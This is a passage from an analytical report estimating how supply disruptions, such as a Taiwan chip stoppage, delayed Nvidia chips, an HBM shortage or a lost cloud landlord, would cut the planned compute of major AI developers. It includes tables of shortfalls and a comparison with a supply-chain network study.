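| Routing to smaller models, less reasoning by default | days, if the models exist | worse answers to some questions |
| Better caching | days to weeks | little, but it helps only with repeated text |
| Training a smaller model to replace a large one | weeks to months | computing capacity for the training |
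| A new training method | months, and it may fail | many experiments |

The times are rough estimates, but their order is fairly reliable. New training methods take longest to reach users because researchers have to test them on small models, then on larger ones, and then wait for the next big training run.

Savings in serving can also protect research. Suppose a developer planned to have 100 units of capacity, half for customers and half for R&D, and a shock leaves it with 62.5. If it serves its customers as planned, research gets 12.5 units, a cut of 75%. If routing and usage limits reduce the capacity that customers need to 30 units, research gets 32.5, a cut of 35%. Usage limits help most at busy hours, since demand peaks when people are awake while training runs around the clock. In quiet hours, the developer can use serving chips for small experiments, although a large training run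 couldn't easily use chips that are only available for part of the day.

Raising prices would also reduce use, but Heim thought the developers preferred usage limits because these let everyone keep some access. He explained that flat monthly subscriptions make shortages worse because a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the company roughly ten times as much to serve but pays the same fee.

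### Which developers have slack left

OpenAI probably has the most room to reduce the compute it uses for serving. It has around a billion users and could move free users to smaller models with lower usage limits. It has already made some of these savings, since it routes queries automatically as part of its normal service and began shutting down its video generator, Sora, in spring 2026. Strict limits on free users would also drive some of them to competitors.

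Anthropic has less slack of this kind because it made many of the easy cuts in the spring of 2026. It has since raised its usage limits and could tighten them again, but its customers have already been through this once. The computing it uses for R&D is still a larger reserve. Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research might let it get more out of each experiment than a developer that relies on people, though its rivals increasingly work the same way.

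The reserves of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI consist mostly of chips that other parts of their companies use or rent out. Getting those chips back depends very little on better algorithms. SpaceXAI also has little computing capacity to save by serving Grok more efficiently, since Grok had capacity to spare when the rentals began.

Chinese developers have had the strongest reasons to reduce their compute use. DeepSeek built large compute savings into V3 nearly two years before the latest restrictions, and Moonshot had paused new subscriptions. These developers may well find further savings, and their experience with few chips should help them do so faster than an American developer facing its first severe shortage. But each new saving is likely to be harder to find than the last, whereas a developer that has never had to save compute can start with methods DeepSeek has already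 published.

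## The same disruptions applied to each developer

Better software and algorithms take weeks or months to help, so a developer first has to get through the initial loss. Four disruptions, each applied to every developer over one year, give an idea of how large it would be:

- Taiwan's chip output, including packaging, stops for six months.
- Nvidia's newest generation slips by two quarters.
- Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fall by a fifth.
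- A developer's largest landlord, meaning the company that rents it the most capacity, ends the contract.

### Growth rates and chip shares

The exposure formula needs to know how fast each developer plans to grow and which chips it is waiting for.

| Developer | Planned growth in the year | Share of additions from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.2- to 4.5-fold | 80–100% |
| Anthropic | 5.7-fold | 5–45%, most likely about 32% |
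| Google DeepMind | 3.8-fold | 0–25% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4.0-fold | 84% |
| SpaceXAI | 2.5- to 3.75-fold | 100% |
| Chinese developers together | 1.3- to 2-fold | 33–68% |

The growth rates for Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta are based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. OpenAI grew 4.5-fold over that period, but forecasts for 2027 imply that its power capacity will grow only 2.2-fold. SpaceX hopes to go from about 2 gigawatts to between 5 and 7.5 in 2027. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the low figures for OpenAI and SpaceX, which are based on power, probably understate their growth in computing.

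The 32% for Anthropic is Nvidia's share, by value, of the contracts Anthropic has disclosed. Nvidia chips could have made up between 5% and 45% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. They made up a quarter of Alphabet's fleet, but DeepMind may use hardly any of them. The lower figure for OpenAI allows for the AMD chips and the custom chips OpenAI expects in 2027.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Huawei's reported production plan for 2026, plus smuggled Nvidia chips equal to half that amount, would add about a third to China's 2.8 million H100e, and a third of the added capacity would be foreign. The upper figures assume that China's capacity doubles and that foreign chips keep their 68% share of it, which would require Chinese companies to keep renting abroad despite the November rule. Almost all the foreign chips are Nvidia's.

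### How much each disruption removes

A six-month stoppage in Taiwan removes half of the year's deliveries of every chip family that TSMC makes, assuming deliveries are spread evenly over the year and production then resumes at the planned volume. If the stoppage began in January, chips already in assembly or transit would keep reaching data centres for about three months, but the whole gap in deliveries would still fall within the year.

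A delay to a new Nvidia generation reduces supply less, because buyers can take the previous generation instead. In the GB200 example, the loss is 43% on half a year's chips, or 21.6% of the year's deliveries.

Nomura's forecasts suggest that this kind of substitution is realistic. In late November 2026, the bank cut its estimate of the year's Rubin supply by 19%, to 1.63 million chips, and moved some deliveries into 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*, 2026). The missing chips would have filled about 5,400 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. But Nomura lowered its forecast for those racks by only 2,000, from 62,000 to 60,000 (杨, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, 2026). It apparently expects older Blackwell chips to fill most of the gap.

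The delay Nomura describes lasts only a few months and affects part of the supply. The rumoured delay of the Kyber rack to 2028 would be more serious.

If the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fell by 20%, each developer's loss would depend on whether memory makers cut supply to every chip family equally or protected Nvidia's orders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 69% in 2025, compared with 8% for Google, 7% for AMD and 6% for Amazon. If Nvidia were fully protected, the other buyers would lose about 65% of their supply.

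The loss of a landlord has to be estimated separately for each developer. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it divides its fleet between cloud companies. Oracle's site in Abilene had about 250,000 H100e in September 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. CoreWeave had about 781,000 at the end of the year and probably earned a fifth of its revenue from OpenAI, which would correspond to another 156,000. Those two suppliers account for less than a quarter of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, so Microsoft may have supplied as much as three quarters. Microsoft's share has probably fallen since, as Oracle and Amazon have added capacity. Oracle has the largest contract, with about 41% of the value of OpenAI's commitments, so a reasonable range for the largest landlord's share of OpenAI's compute is 40–75%.

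SpaceX will probably be Anthropic's largest landlord by spending in spring 2027, supplying an estimated 29–35% of Anthropic's fleet. Google rents about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX, which would be about 5% of DeepMind's capacity if DeepMind used all of it and grew as fast in 2026 as in 2025. Meta's reported Oracle contract would supply roughly 7% of its lab's capacity on the same assumption. SpaceXAI rented at most about 10% of its fleet at the end of 2025. For China, the figure is the share of the country's capacity that companies rent abroad from all landlords combined, because there are no estimates for individual developers.

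### The results

The first four columns of results give the shortfall at the end of the year as a share of planned capacity. The last column gives the share of working capacity that a developer loses on the day the owner of its rented chips withdraws them. All figures assume no replacements (r = 0).

| Developer | Taiwan stops for six months | Nvidia's newest chip is two quarters late | HBM falls by a fifth, equal cuts | HBM falls by a fifth, Nvidia served first | Largest landlord leaves |
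|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27–39% | 9–17% | 11–16% | 0–7% | 40–75% |
| Anthropic | 41% | 1–8% | 16% | 30–51% | 29–35% |
| Google DeepMind | 37% | 0–4% | 15% | 36–48% | up to 5% |
| Meta's AI lab | 38% | 14% | 15% | 8% | up to 7% |
| SpaceXAI | 30–37% | 13–16% | 12–15% | 0% | up to 10% |
| Chinese developers together | 4–17% | 2–7% | 2–9% | 0–6% | up to 36% |

If Nvidia's deliveries halved and no older chips filled the gap, the shortfalls in the Nvidia column would more than double. OpenAI would end the year with 39% less compute than it would have had without the disruption, assuming its compute would otherwise have grown 4.5-fold on Nvidia chips alone. DeepMind would have 9% less, assuming 3.8-fold growth with a quarter of the added compute coming from Nvidia chips.

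### A late Nvidia chip separates the developers

OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI buy or rent mostly Nvidia chips, and a late Nvidia generation could leave each of them about 15% below plan. Anthropic and DeepMind would lose much less. Anthropic's chip mix is uncertain, but even if Nvidia supplied 45% of Anthropic's additions, its shortfall would be only about half the upper figure for OpenAI.

OpenAI's range is wide because the lower figure assumes both slower growth and more suppliers. Slower growth reduces the shortfall more than adding suppliers does. If OpenAI grew 2.2-fold and still bought only from Nvidia, its shortfall would fall from 17% to 12%. If it kept growing 4.5-fold but got a fifth of its additions from other suppliers, the shortfall would fall to 13%. A developer can therefore become less exposed to Nvidia because its growth slows, even if its suppliers stay the same.

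### Taiwan and memory reach every American developer

Diversification gives the American developers almost no protection against a stoppage in Taiwan, because TSMC makes nearly every chip they are waiting for. Their shortfalls depend on how fast their fleets were due to grow, but most are similar because additional growth matters less when growth is already fast. A fleet due to grow fourfold would end the year 37.5% short, and one due to grow eightfold would be 44% short. For the same reason, errors in the growth estimates have a limited effect. If Anthropic grew threefold instead of 5.7-fold, its shortfall would be 33% instead of 41%.

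A larger shortfall doesn't always mean a longer delay. By the delay formula, Anthropic would reach its planned year-end capacity about 3.7 months late. SpaceXAI, at the upper end of its planned growth, would be about 4.1 months late, even though its shortfall is smaller. Anthropic would catch up sooner because it was growing faster. Both figures assume that planned growth resumes after the stoppage and that algorithms don't improve.

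That assumption may be too optimistic. A disaster that stopped Taiwan's factories for six months would probably also stop work on new ones, which would make every later delivery six months late. The American developers would then be 48–58% short if they grew at their 2025 rates or, for SpaceX, at the upper end of its plan. However, Nvidia could sell from stock. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, equal to 40% of OpenAI's fleet at the time. Nvidia probably intended them for China and may have sold many since.

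The developers would differ more than the table suggests, because some have parent companies that could redirect chips they use elsewhere or rent out. Google could protect DeepMind completely and still leave its other businesses with slightly more capacity than they had at the start of the year. If Meta did the same for its AI lab, its recommendation systems would end the year with slightly less capacity than they started with. SpaceX could roughly halve SpaceXAI's shortfall by taking back every chip it rents out. OpenAI and Anthropic have no sister companies to take chips from.

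One company's reserve can include chips that another company is using. If SpaceX responded to a Taiwan stoppage by ending its agreements with Anthropic, Anthropic's year-end shortfall would rise from 41% to about 47%. The damage would be much worse in the first few months, when the new chips that normally make up for a lost contract would not be arriving.

If memory makers responded to a shortage by cutting supply to all their customers equally, the American developers would all lose about the same. If contracts required the memory makers to supply Nvidia first, SpaceXAI would lose nothing, while DeepMind and Anthropic, the developers best protected against a disruption at Nvidia, would be the worst affected.

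Designers can also put less memory on each chip. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reported that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with much less HBM because of doubts about supply in 2027. If HBM supply fell by 20%, Nvidia could still ship as many chips as planned by putting 20% less memory on each one. There would then be no shortfall in H100e, but developers would need more chips to hold a large model.

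### Why Chinese developers lose less

Chinese developers fare well in the Taiwan column partly because Huawei's chips now come from SMIC instead of TSMC, and because export controls have already removed much of the supply that a stoppage could take away. China also expects to add only a third to its capacity, so losing some of those additions can't put it very far below plan.

Chinese developers' low exposure is a poor measure of their strength. China as a whole plans capacity of 3.7–5.6 million H100e, while OpenAI alone would have 7.9 million after another year like 2025. Even after losing 39% of that, OpenAI would have 4.8 million.

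China also depends more on foreign suppliers than the division into foreign and domestic chips suggests, because CXMT can't make enough HBM for Huawei's plans. The upper figures in the memory columns assume that the rest comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron and that the cuts affect Huawei too. If Huawei could rely on its stockpile, those figures would be lower.

### Losing a landlord

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only American developers that would lose a large share of their accelerators if their biggest compute provider withdrew. OpenAI would lose more, but Anthropic's loss is more likely, because SpaceX has a 90-day exit clause in its contract with Anthropic and no public document gives Oracle or Microsoft a comparable right to drop OpenAI.

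A developer that loses a supplier recovers more slowly if that supplier was also due to provide its future capacity. SpaceX should have delivered all the capacity it is due to supply to Anthropic by the end of 2026. If SpaceX then withdrew and Anthropic's other suppliers delivered on time, the shortfall would fall from 32% of planned capacity to 16% once the planned fleet had doubled, and to 6% once it had grown 5.7-fold. OpenAI is relying on Oracle for new data centres as well as existing ones. If Oracle supplied 41% of both and withdrew, OpenAI would still be 41% short of its planned capacity at the end of the year.

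Some of Anthropic's replacements may come late. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX can give notice as early as January 2027, about nine months before nearly all the payments on Anthropic's conditional contracts are expected to start.

A developer could replace more of its lost capacity in this case than in the others, because the chips still exist and its rivals aren't short of them. SpaceX could rent Anthropic's old chips to a customer that then no longer needed capacity elsewhere, leaving that capacity for Anthropic to rent. But if SpaceX kept the chips for Grok, no capacity would return to the rental market.

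### What the table leaves out

Price rises can have nearly the same effect as missing chips. If computing capacity became 20% more expensive and OpenAI could not increase its budget, it would buy 17% less new capacity. At 4.5-fold growth, it would end the year 13% short, compared with 16% after an equal cut in memory. 杨 reports that Nomura expects AI server revenue to grow 143% in 2027 while the number of units grows 54%, which implies 58% more revenue per server. Part of that increase reflects better servers, but memory and packaging are also getting more expensive. Anthropic already spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Long contracts would protect it from price rises for a while, but not on capacity it has yet to order.

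Developers would also bid against each other for scarce chips, which the table leaves out by giving each one the same percentage cut in a given chip family. Nomura expects SpaceX to need about 7 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, and SpaceX and the specialised cloud companies together to account for 55–60% of Nvidia's rack sales. If SpaceX paid more to get its full order during a shortage, OpenAI and Meta would lose more than the table shows. Google and Meta could use their large profits to outbid others too, while OpenAI would have to raise more money from investors who could see that its growth was behind schedule.

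Governments might allocate chips themselves rather than leave it to bidding. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones, and the January 2026 rule on H200 exports already gave American customers priority over Chinese ones. After a stoppage in Taiwan, the US government might well reserve chips for the military or for developers it considered important. Such a decision could outweigh every contract in the table, and there is no good way to predict which developers it would favour.

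Developers compete with each other, so what a rival loses matters too. If developer A falls short by X(A) and developer B by X(B), A's capacity relative to B's changes by a factor of:

**(1 − X(A)) / (1 − X(B))**

After another year of growth like 2025's, OpenAI would have about 7.9 million H100e and DeepMind about 6.0 million. A two-quarter delay at Nvidia would reduce those to about 6.6 million and 5.7 million, so OpenAI's lead would shrink from 33% to 15%. If Nvidia's deliveries halved without any replacement, OpenAI would have 4.8 million and DeepMind 5.4 million, putting DeepMind ahead even though it would also lose capacity. A Taiwan stoppage would barely change their ratio.

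It would change the ratio between the United States and China much more. If the American developers lost 39% and the Chinese ones 4–17%, China's capacity relative to theirs would rise by 36–57%. Thompson worries about the safety of TSMC's factories partly because of this kind of gain. The calculation leaves out the other effects of a war, such as sanctions or the loss of China's imported chipmaking equipment.

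### How this compares with a map of the supply chain

Cen and colleagues approached the same problem by counting relationships. They started from 36 model developers and used a language model to extract links between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. After filtering, the network has 4,520 organisations and about 37,500 links, including supply deals, investments and partnerships. They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Four of the others had sources they could no longer check, and one was listed with the wrong status.

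Google has the most links, and Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps. SpringRank is the most useful measure for finding who supplies whom. It ranks an organisation higher the more it supplies others and the less they supply it. TSMC ranks first, which agrees with the table, where a stoppage in Taiwan is the most damaging disruption for every American developer whose suppliers keep their contracts.

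The two approaches point to different chokepoints. Cen and colleagues count each organisation's direct partners outside its own cluster to find those that connect different clusters. In the part of the network that covers chips and computing, Nvidia has 165 such partners and AMD has 48. TSMC comes eighth with 27, behind Intel and OpenAI. None of the three HBM makers is in the top ten. Yet OpenAI would lose more than twice as much capacity from six months without TSMC as from a two-quarter delay at Nvidia. AMD, meanwhile, supplies only a small share of the chips in the table.

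TSMC ranks low because the measure counts only direct partners, and TSMC sells to a few designers, who then sell to everyone else. The measure also gives a small trial of AMD chips the same weight as a contract for a million TPUs, because it counts documented relationships and not volumes. SpringRank has a similar weakness. It ranks Groq, a much smaller chip company, second only to TSMC and above Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs.

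Cen and colleagues' measure of concentration has the same problem. Links in the chips and computing part of the network are as concentrated as they would be among 18 equal organisations. The HBM market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal companies, according to Akimitsu's figures, which use market shares. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration in their network.

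The network is better than the table for tracing how one failure leads to another. The table treats the four disruptions as separate events, but Oracle, AMD, SoftBank, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to one cluster in the network, and money as well as chips passes between them. A lender's doubts about one of them could delay data centres for another even without a chip shortage. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data, with investment recorded in each. Anthropic and Google appear together in 44. A supplier might keep serving a customer during a shortage because of such long-standing ties, which would lower some of the losses in the table, but a count of documents can't show by how much.
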